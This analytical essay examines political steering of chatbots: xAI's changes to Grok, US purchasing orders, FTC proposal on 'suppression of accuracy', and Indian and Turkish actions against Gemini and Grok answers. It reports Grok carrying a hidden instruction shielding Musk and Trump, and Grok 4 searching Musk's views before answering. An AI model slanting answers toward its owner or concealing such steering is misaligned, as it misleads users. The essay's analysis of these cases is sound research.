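Musk's main argument is that he is correcting an existing slant. He says Grok learned from a web full of left-leaning media and so repeats their opinions. This claim has some support. Most chatbots do lean left by the available measures, including the Washington Post's test, and The New Republic concedes this in an article that attacks Musk. A developer who finds an inherited bias must either leave it or change it, and changing it is also a form of steering.

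The argument is weaker when applied to what xAI did. Studies supported the June answer on political violence that annoyed Musk, and the prompt that followed produced the opposite answer. The answer on the greatest threat to civilization had no media error to correct, so the change replaced one debatable opinion with another that Musk held. The Times also found the version without the public prompt more neutral. Musk's supporters could fairly reply that resembling ChatGPT does not prove neutrality. But someone trying to remove a bias would check the answers against evidence or a range of opinion, whereas the known changes followed complaints on X.

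To its credit, xAI added an instruction for Grok not to follow Musk's stated beliefs, and did so within days of the first reports. The instruction limits the owner's influence.

The second defense is openness. In February 2025, Babuschkin said he was glad that xAI kept the prompts open, and the company has published them since May of that year. This openness has been useful. Users found the February instruction because Grok would reveal it, and the Times could recreate old versions of Grok only because their prompts were available. Many companies keep theirs secret. But the published record lacks the May 2025 prompt and the sentence that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts, two of the texts that outsiders most needed to see.

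Outsiders can test for prompt changes themselves rather than rely entirely on what xAI publishes. Kröger and Barkett took the published Grok 4 prompt and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian slant. They asked general questions under both prompts and tested whether the answers differed by more than chance. In 50 trials, the method detected all 37 changes of prompt and raised no false alarm in the other 13. However, it doesn't show what kind of change was made, and even a spelling mistake in a prompt may trigger it.

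Published prompts also do not show how a model was trained. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions came from the model rather than the prompt, and the same may be true of Grok 4.3's different treatment of liberals and conservatives. Someone who had read every prompt on GitHub could not have predicted the searches and might not be able to explain the difference in treatment.

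## The US campaign against "woke AI"

Musk could order changes to Grok because he owns the company that makes it. The US government doesn't own any of the big chatbots, and the First Amendment generally prevents it from telling private companies what to say about politics, so it can't copy China's approval rules. Since July 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has instead relied on the government's more ordinary powers to choose what it buys and to act against businesses that deceive their customers.

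### The order on what agencies may buy

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". An executive order instructs federal agencies and isn't a law that binds companies directly.

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to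 the end user".

That exception lets a model write a partisan speech when someone asks for one. It also lets developers comply by disclosing political judgments, which they can do by showing the agency their system prompt, specifications or test results. If a company breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

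The order names only one ideology, and all three of its examples of bad behavior concern race or gender, although its principles sound even-handed. It also says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. At the signing, however, Trump said, "I encourage all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

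### The administration's case

The administration argues that developers have secretly slanted their models and that a buyer is entitled to ask for one without a slant. The order's best example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in its pictures. The model was Google's Gemini, and this happened in February 2024. Google had adjusted its image generator to show a range of people, and later admitted that it hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Google made the adjustment deliberately and didn't tell the people who asked for the pictures, though it didn't intend the absurd results.

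In another, much weaker example, a model said that nobody should "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. An answer to such a strange question is little evidence of how the model would handle ordinary tasks, such as processing a tax form. But the wider complaint has some support, since most chatbots lean left in tests.

The government also has good reasons to care about the models it uses. For example, a partisan model would be a poor choice for summarizing public comments on a new regulation. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fiercely attack the later consumer-law proposal in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), but even they accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models that the government buys.

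### What the budget office told agencies to ask

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House. Its director issued them on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The document repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI", which makes its wording more neutral than the order's.

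The memo covers every language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, although it encourages them to follow the principles where practicable. Agencies must ask each vendor for at least four things: the rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. If an agency needs more, for instance because the public will use the model, it can also ask about:

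- the system prompt, and what kinds of output the filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired questions on political topics
- any training that took place outside the United States
- any changes made to comply with the rules of another government, which would include a US state
- any prompts, filters or further training added by a reseller.

These questions cover most of the stages at which someone could steer a model. An agency that asked all of them would know far more about a commercial chatbot than outside researchers usually do. But the answers go to the agency, and the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them.

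The memo also sets no test or pass mark, unlike China's standard. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to an existing contract only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they extend it.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The order and the memo were still in effect in December 2026. The memo will expire on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise.

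### A stricter contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, wants to put the principles into a standard contract clause. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, for comment in March 2026. Most of the draft is about protecting government data, but the part on neutrality goes further than the order.

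The draft restores the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and drops the exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. The contractor "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output. A developer that published a political instruction could meet the order's disclosure requirement and still violate the clause.

Under the draft, the government can test a model at any time, using its own questions. It can look for bias, untruthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and it doesn't have to show the company the questions or the scoring method. If the model does badly, the government can suspend its use until the company fixes the problem. Companies therefore have to guess what the government would object to, much as Chinese companies do when they compile their own keyword lists. They have much less at stake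 than the Chinese companies, though, because if they fail they lose a customer rather than their right to operate.

The draft also bans refusals based on the company's "discretionary policies". The model would therefore have to provide any analysis the government asked for, even if the company's own rules didn't allow it. The draft states that the company doesn't have to retrain the model, so it would presumably have to change its prompts or filters instead.

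GSA published a second draft on June 17, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Most of the changes help contractors. The new draft exempts language models built into common commercial products, and it replaces some of the rules on where AI must come from with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

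Neutrality is the one area where the second draft is stricter, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model followed the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. A company that resells someone else's model and has no control over its training would find this hard to promise.

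Comments on the second draft closed on August 3, 2026, when the clause was still a proposal. GSA can adopt it through formal rulemaking or by a "deviation", an exception to its normal contract rules, as Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) notes.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Unlike the purchasing rules, which apply only to companies that want government business, consumer law applies to everyone who sells a chatbot. A state official was the first to use it in this campaign.

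In July 2025, about two weeks before Trump signed his order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Someone had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, from best to worst. Three had put Trump last, and one had refused to answer. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a distorted answer could break Missouri's law against deceptive business practices. He demanded internal documents on how they select or suppress information, and suggested they might not deserve the immunity that federal law gives websites for what other people post.

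His argument was flawed because no correct ranking of presidents on antisemitism exists, so a chatbot that obeys the request has to give an opinion. The letters also contained no evidence that anyone at the companies had chosen the answer. The answer may have come from the training text, and the same chatbot might have given a different ranking if asked again.

No lawsuit appears to have followed, and Bailey left office that September. But his argument that a company deceives its customers if it advertises factual answers and gives political ones returned a year later in a more careful form.

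### The FTC's theory of deception

On December 11, 2025, the same day as the budget office memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which mainly targets state regulation of AI. It asks officials to propose a national law that would override conflicting state laws. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to explain how the FTC Act applies when a state requires changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

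On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", according to the agency's press release (FTC, 2026).

The argument relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) and Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, set out the steps:

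1. Since 1984, the FTC has treated a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.
2. AI companies promise accuracy. Anthropic has advertised Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", for example, and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".
3. Consumers therefore expect a chatbot to aim for the best answer it can give. Most also take the answer at face value. The FTC cites a Forbes column according to which more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking.
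4. A company defeats this expectation if it secretly designs its model to pursue some other goal. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count.
5. A company can avoid the problem by telling users about the other goal. A line in the terms of service isn't enough, and the notice must be more prominent and lasting the further the model departs from what users expect.

This reasoning works well for some cases, such as the hidden instruction that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025. Few Grok users would have expected such an instruction in a "truth-seeking" assistant, and many would have wanted to know about it.

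The FTC also mentions companies that alter answers under political or public pressure. If one of the four companies had quietly moved Trump up the ranking after receiving Bailey's letter, the change would have closely fitted the FTC's description of deception.

The theory is much less convincing as a general standard. The FTC describes AI models as working to "distill all of human knowledge", which is close to the common picture of a chatbot as a summary of what people have written. In that picture, the accurate answer is already in the model, and ideology enters only when someone interferes. The three digital rights groups reply that no untouched model exists, because post-training always depends on people's choices about which answers are better. Another law firm, ZwillGen, also accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build these systems in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026).

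This objection is right about tone and emphasis. A developer has to decide whether an answer about abortion should begin with the fetus or the pregnant woman, and neither order is more accurate. But that doesn't make all steering equally acceptable. We can recognize an instruction to hide criticism of the owner as a distortion without knowing what a perfectly neutral model would look like.

The FTC doesn't explain how to distinguish ordinary safety training from ideological steering. In a footnote, it admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". This uncertainty makes it hard for companies to comply.

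The statement was still a proposal when comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets existing law. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a court.

### The claim about Colorado

The FTC cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a state law that could force companies into hidden steering. The original act targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that unfairly disadvantage people because of race, sex or similar characteristics. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A court temporarily barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the act, and in May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on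 January 1, 2027.

Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed its original rules when the FTC made its proposal. The FTC acknowledges the change but argues in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns".

Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and its scores predict performance accurately but are lower on average for one ethnic group. The company fears a discrimination claim, so it adjusts the scores but still advertises them as the most accurate available. Under the FTC's theory, the company has deceived its customers, even if it made the change to comply with Colorado law. The FTC adds that federal law overrides, or *preempts*, conflicting state laws.

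The new law covers automated systems that help decide matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. The three groups note that it excludes AI not intended for such decisions, so it has little to do with how an ordinary chatbot answers questions about politics. It requires companies to document their systems and notify the people affected, which adds information without hiding any.

The FTC's remedy, disclosure, also seems to remove the conflict. If disclosure cures the deception, the software company can adjust its scores for Colorado, tell its customers and obey both laws. The two would be incompatible only if a state law required the adjustment and also forbade the company to disclose it, which Colorado's doesn't appear to do.

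Courts have also been unwilling to let agencies turn policy statements into binding rules. The three groups cite a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the Federal Communications Commission had relied on its own policy statement rather than a power Congress had given it. The preemption claim is untested but probably the weakest part of the FTC's proposal.

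### Who decides what is accurate?

The proposal drew comments from groups that often disagree with one another, including the privacy center EPIC (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2026) and the free-market R Street Institute. R Street shares the administration's dislike of state AI laws. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills across the country and calls for Congress to set a national framework. But it also warns that the FTC could open a "Pandora's Box" and tells the agency to stay out of "algorithmic speech policing".

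The three digital rights groups make the fullest legal argument. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, which also promise to report the truth and whose readers rely on that promise. If a federal agency could examine a newspaper for undisclosed ideology and order it to print a prominent warning, almost everyone would call this censorship. The groups believe developers make similar editorial choices when they train and instruct a model. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on social media, which held that the government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers biased.

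The comparison depends on the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage of a lawsuit that they do. FIRE, a free-speech group, then filed a brief in that case arguing that they are speech. The ACLU (2026) argues in its comment to the FTC that the Constitution protects some uses of AI models as speech but not others.

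Another question is who would judge accuracy. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines don't cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim". A chatbot that follows the scientific evidence on vaccines and autism would therefore contradict the government that wants to police its accuracy. The three groups add that a future administration could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on climate change or American history.

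Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* goes too far in claiming that the FTC could punish a company because its model gave information about slavery. The proposal is about companies that override accurate answers, not companies whose models describe the history of slavery accurately. But the fear is understandable, because the FTC's examples include a developer who corrects supposed "historical injustices" in the facts and a company that puts "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Companies can see from these examples which kind of steering worries the commission most.

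The three groups agree that ordinary deception law may apply when a company promises one thing and secretly builds another, but they reject requiring a company to publish a notice describing its own values as contrary to accuracy. They suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the prompt already exists and publishing it doesn't force anyone to profess a belief. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some openness about prompts.

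That would be a better rule than the FTC's, since no official would have to judge any political answers. It would still leave some of the gaps that remained after xAI published Grok's prompts, most importantly the choices made in training.

### When a condition of purchase reaches the public

The government has more legal freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but that freedom has limits. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in order to receive money to fight AIDS. The government could decide what its program paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the program.

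That line is hard to draw for language models. If an agency wants a neutral system prompt for its own staff, the company can write one without changing its public chatbot. But the order covers how a model was "developed", and a company usually trains one model for all its customers. Training it differently to satisfy the government would also change the answers for everyone else. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) expected the order to affect the whole industry because the government is such a large customer.

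For now, companies seem more likely to add special instructions to the government version of a model than to retrain it. The draft clause tests the model "as deployed and configured for government users", so a company could pass with those instructions alone. Retraining a model for one customer would cost much more and might annoy other customers.

### Persuasion, threats and the law on jawboning

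Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it with government action to suppress speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court called this a system of informal censorship and ruled against the commission.

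The court confirmed the rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

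By these standards, Bailey's letters look worse than Trump's remark at the signing. A state attorney general can sue, and Bailey cited a law and demanded documents. Trump's encouragement to "all American companies" carried no threat against those that ignored it. The FTC's proposal falls between the two because it names no company as a target but comes from an agency that can open an expensive investigation. The three digital rights groups argue that a vague standard and the fear of such costs are enough to make companies change their products, whatever a court might later decide.

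They also accuse the administration of favoritism. Grok's troubles in 2025 fit the FTC's theory better than anything critics have found in other chatbots, yet the groups know of no federal action against xAI over them. They contrast this with the treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in February 2026 when he ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

This is a fair reason for suspicion, but two of the details are weaker than the groups suggest. They mention that xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million soon after Grok praised Hitler, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts of the same size in the same program. The quarrel with Anthropic was mainly about its limits on military use of its models, not Claude's political answers. Still, a company that watched the president attack a competitor as "woke" and cut off its government business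 might become more careful about politics.

Such an effect is difficult to prove in court. Missouri was the lead plaintiff in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) and accused the Biden administration of pressuring social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that government pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. A year later, Missouri's attorney general wrote to companies about what their chatbots said.

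Chatbot users would find it even harder to meet this requirement because, unlike someone whose post disappears, they can't see that an answer about a president has changed slightly, let alone why. The AI company could sue more easily, but it may prefer a government contract to a lawsuit.

### Have any answers changed?

No public evidence shows that any company changed its chatbot's political answers because of the orders, the memo, the draft clause, the FTC's proposal or Bailey's letters. No leaked prompt, employee account or before-and-after test connects a change to this campaign.

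The digital rights groups give one example of successful pressure, but it concerns social media rather than chatbots. They suggest that Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts after the FTC invited complaints about censorship by technology companies. The timing is doubtful, because Meta announced its best-known changes to those rules in January 2025 and the FTC made its request in February.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their models' political neutrality in the autumn of 2025. The order might have influenced them, given the timing, but they also had commercial reasons, since their customers come from all parties.

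The available tests show little sign of a general shift to the right. In Convovo's election test, 15 months after the order, OpenAI's model still nearly always preferred the Democrat. Grok moved towards the Republicans, but its owner had promised such changes before the order. These tests can't rule out smaller effects, such as a softer answer about Trump or a refusal to rank presidents. They also used the versions sold to the public or to software companies. The versions configured for federal agencies are the most likely to have changed, but outside researchers can't normally test them.

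## Government pressure over particular answers

Officials in India and Turkey have reacted to particular answers, whereas the US campaign is about how companies build their models in general. The Indian and Turkish cases are easier to follow because each starts with a published text and an official who objected to it on a known date.

### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024, about two months before voting began in India's general election, a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist", the South China Morning Post reported. The answer cited the Hindu nationalism of Modi's party, the BJP, and its treatment of dissenters and religious minorities, according to GZERO Media's *A warning from India*. Screenshots of the answer spread on X. They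 also showed that Gemini had not answered similarly when asked about Donald Trump or Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

GZERO calls the answer "a mere synopsis of expert opinion", which is roughly right, since Gemini attributed the word "fascist" to experts. But the comparison with other leaders gives the complaint some merit, because a politician's supporters have reason to ask why an assistant discusses an accusation against him but avoids it for others. The screenshots don't prove that Gemini did this consistently, however. An expert interviewed in Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI* pointed out that the answer can change when someone repeats the question.

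On February 23, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of India's IT rules and "several provisions of the Criminal code", which he did not name. According to Scroll.in's *‘IT Act violation’, says Union minister on Google AI tool’s reply*, the rule bars intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content) from hosting or publishing obscene or otherwise illegal information.

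By the next day Google had said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The Tribune reported that Chandrasekhar replied, "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law".

His legal argument had an obvious weakness because the rule is about content that passes through a platform, such as a user's post, but Google's own model wrote this answer. It's also unclear what made the answer illegal. afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses* reported that the government was about to send Google a formal notice, but there is no sign that the government did or that a court ever considered the question.

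Within about a day, Google made a change to address the problem with Gemini's answer, so it never had to test the argument. Google did not say what it had changed. The speed suggests a new instruction or a filter, but outsiders can't tell which.

### The advisory of March 2024

On March 1, a week after Chandrasekhar's post, the ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a pop-up and guard against bias. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India’s New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the advisory to the answer about Modi and describes it as part of a tougher approach to foreign technology companies before the election.

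Read literally, the advisory could have given the ministry a veto over almost any chatbot, because every language model makes mistakes and Google had just admitted that Gemini was unreliable on politics. China's filing system is somewhat similar, but it has published tests.

Two weeks later, on March 15, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that required companies to label unreliable models instead of asking for permission. It presumably did so because the industry had objected, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry sent the new advisory to eight services, including Google (for Gemini) and Microsoft (for OpenAI).

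Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the quick withdrawal as evidence that the government is agile. The withdrawal removed the most restrictive part, but Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* notes that the new version also widened the definition of unlawful content from content that breaks the IT rules to content that breaks any applicable law. Companies still had to guess whether an unflattering answer about the prime minister was legal, and they had more laws to consider.

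Gemini's answer about Modi and fascism probably wasn't the only reason for the advisory. The ministry was already working on AI before that answer, and had written to the same eight services about deepfakes in December 2023.

In 2024, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, in India and elsewhere, and sent users to its search engine instead. The minister's complaint can't have been the original reason, because Google had announced the plan in December 2023, two months before the complaint.

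Such limits make things easier for companies, because an assistant that says nothing about an election can't insult a candidate, but users lose more than companies do. Anil Bandhakavi of Logically, a company that debunks misinformation, told Scroll.in that standardized replies to sensitive political questions could make chatbots less able to give nuanced answers that fit the context.

### Turkey's order against 50 Grok posts

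Each of Grok's public posts on X has its own web address, so a court can order a single answer blocked, which it can't do with a private conversation in an app.

In early July 2025, the same week that Grok praised Hitler, it also responded to certain questions from users in Turkish with offensive posts about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation under laws that make such insults a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The authorities also accused Grok of insulting religious values.

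On July 9, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ordered a block on about 50 posts, and the telecommunications regulator, BTK, enforced it. The transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said Turkey had not banned Grok completely but would if necessary.

The authorities used two legal powers. The criminal investigation was about insults, but the court's order cited national security and public order, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. These are the grounds in Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651. Under the insult laws, a speaker can be imprisoned, but it's hard to say who the speaker is when a chatbot wrote the insult. Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's lawyers in Turkey, wrote that he had never imagined Grok might "face direct criminal prosecution and have to defend itself", according to Al-Monitor (2025). A blocking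 order avoids this problem because it applies to a web address, so the court doesn't have to identify a speaker.

X deleted some of the posts for everyone and hid others only from users in Turkey. It may have deleted posts under its own rules and not because of the court. Grok's account said that week that xAI was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to ban hate speech. The version of this statement quoted in Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) doesn't mention Turkey, so the statement may have been mainly about the posts on Hitler.

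Global Voices also asked Grok about the ruling, and Grok replied that it was still available to Turkish users, "just with a bit more caution". That reply alone isn't good evidence that xAI had made Grok more careful. The court's order only blocked existing posts, so it didn't prevent Grok from writing the same insult again if another user asked.

### The order that X did not carry out

In September 2025, a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A. EngelliWeb, a project of Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association that tracks blocked websites, made the order public. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, noted that the public did not seem to know which court had issued it.

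Turkey's order to block Grok's X account went to internet providers, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. Because connections to X are encrypted, a provider generally can't block one account without blocking the whole site, so an order like this depends on X's cooperation. X did not hide the account, and the order had still not been enforced when Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reviewed the cases about a year later.

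X's inaction is surprising because the company usually responds quickly to Turkish requests, as Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, pointed out in July. In May 2025, for example, it blocked the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed opposition candidate for president. X may have been less willing to hide its own product than a politician's account, but it doesn't seem to have explained the difference.

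According to Bianet, the order covers only the Grok account that replies to public posts. Even if it had been fully enforced, someone in Turkey could still have opened the chatbot inside X and asked it about Erdoğan in private.

### From insults to allegations of corruption

Turkish courts have continued to block individual Grok posts. An analysis by the press freedom project Expression Interrupted, which Stockholm Center for Freedom summarizes, found at least 12 in four separate cases up to August 2026. The July 2025 order is not among them:

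| Date given | Posts | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 | A deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without taking the required exam |
| December 2025 | 3 | Stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister |
| March 2026 | 3 | Irregularities in an appointment at Recep Tayyip Erdoğan University |
| August 2026 | 2 | Fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of a lawmaker from a party allied with the government |

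Reuters and others described the July 2025 order as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool, so either that description or the February date is wrong.

These posts are more important politically than the insults of July 2025. Most people would learn little about their government from a chatbot's profanity, but they might want to know whether officials give jobs to relatives. The posts may have been false, since Grok makes mistakes, and an innocent person accused of manipulating the stock market has a legitimate grievance. But the courts relied on national security and public order, and it's hard to see how a post about a missed exam threatens either. A defamation case would at least have required arguments about whether the claim was true.

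In the December case, an Istanbul court blocked 177 news reports and social media posts about the deputy culture minister, Batuhan Mumcu, and his wife. The order also covered a journalist's YouTube channel, posts by an opposition lawmaker and Grok's answers, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. Grok had repeated allegations that were already public, and the court treated its answers like the other reporting it was trying to remove.

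The lawyer Faruk Çayır fears that Turkey will go on to stop AI systems from answering any questions about certain subjects, which he calls preventive censorship. This would be a much bigger step than blocking posts, since xAI would have to change Grok's instructions, filters or training. There's no evidence so far that a Turkish court has ordered this.

The censorship of Grok is also a tiny part of Turkish internet censorship. Nazli reports that the authorities blocked about 310,000 web addresses in 2024, only 938 of them through court rulings.

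In these cases, companies did not respond more to stronger legal powers. An Indian minister's post on X had no legal force, yet Google altered its assistant within about a day. X left a formal Turkish order against a whole account unenforced for about a year. Google had reason to fix an embarrassing answer even without a threat, so we can't attribute the whole change to the minister. But persuading a company to change its assistant gets a government more than blocking posts does, because the change affects every later conversation on the subject.

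### Old laws and worldwide policies

Neither country needed a new AI law to act. This is common, according to The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Together with legal experts, it examined 12 countries and regions and found that governments there often control what AI models can say through existing rules, such as those on national security or anti-state propaganda (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026, *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*).

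The Future of Free Speech's 2025 survey, *That Violates My Policies*, ranked six jurisdictions by how well they protect speech involving generative AI. The United States came first, followed by the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China. India had no dedicated AI law, and the report warns that the country's existing laws could lead companies to remove lawful speech and allow officials to enforce the rules selectively. The minister's reaction to the answer about Modi fits the second concern, since chatbots make unflattering statements about many people and ministers object on behalf of few of them. South Korea's strict defamation laws also restrict AI-generated content. China is the main exception, with detailed rules written for AI.

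Governments can apply existing laws to chatbots immediately, without a debate in parliament. But lawmakers wrote most of these laws for people who speak and platforms that carry their speech, and a chatbot is neither. Officials in both India and Turkey ignored this mismatch. Turkey may later rely on new laws, since ASY Legal's *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* (2025) discusses draft laws from that year.

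Officials sometimes act against speech as individuals rather than on behalf of the state. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, has filed a formal complaint over online abuse linked to Grok, according to a Swissinfo report listed by The Future of Free Speech. Politicians are entitled to use the same laws as anyone else when a chatbot produces abuse about them, but the company that receives such a complaint may struggle to tell it from an attempt to suppress criticism.

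In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal restricted a whole subject by banning chatbots from giving voting advice. According to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, some action was necessary but the ban is too broad, because chatbots could also help people who know little about politics. The one-sided recommendations in Convovo's test of American elections show that the problem is real. Even if the ban is too broad, a published rule has an advantage over pressure on a single company because it applies to every company and lets voters find out why a chatbot won't recommend a candidate.

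A company can adapt its chatbot's answers to each country's laws, much as X hid some posts only in Turkey. But Calvet-Bademunt notes that many technology companies apply the same policies everywhere, so pressure from one government can affect users in other countries. Separate national versions would limit a bad law's effect to the country that passed it, but they would also make it easier for governments to ask for changes, because a company that already adapts its answers for some countries can't claim to be unable to do so for another.

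### What the public can find out

All these cases became known because somebody made them public. The Indian minister posted his complaint on X, and EngelliWeb found the Turkish order. A private call from an official to a company would leave no post or order to find.

In 2026, the Oversight Board tried to find out how often governments apply pressure over particular chatbot answers. It sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies: six in Brazil, four in India, four in Britain, and one each in Germany and South Africa. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Board, describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026). Meta created and funds the Board but had no role in this research.

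The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to:

- get users' prompts, or combined data about prompts
- get a model's answers to users
- have a model produce or withhold specific information
- have a model promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims.

The Board also asked for the legal basis of any requests, and for data and examples. None of the 16 agencies provided the information. South Africa's communications department never formally replied. Twelve others said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's technology department said answering would cost too much, then did not reply when the Board narrowed its request.

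The last two were more evasive. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny that it had most of the information, citing national security and criminal investigations among its reasons. India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal. An agency with no documents wouldn't normally need to protect trade secrets, so the commission may have had some contact with AI companies, though not necessarily about political answers.

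Asare-Kyei concludes that the public is largely uninformed. That conclusion is fair, but the replies are weak evidence of hidden pressure, because many of the 12 agencies may never have made such a request and so had nothing to disclose. The Board also chose countries with workable information laws and left out Turkey and China, where pressure is better documented.

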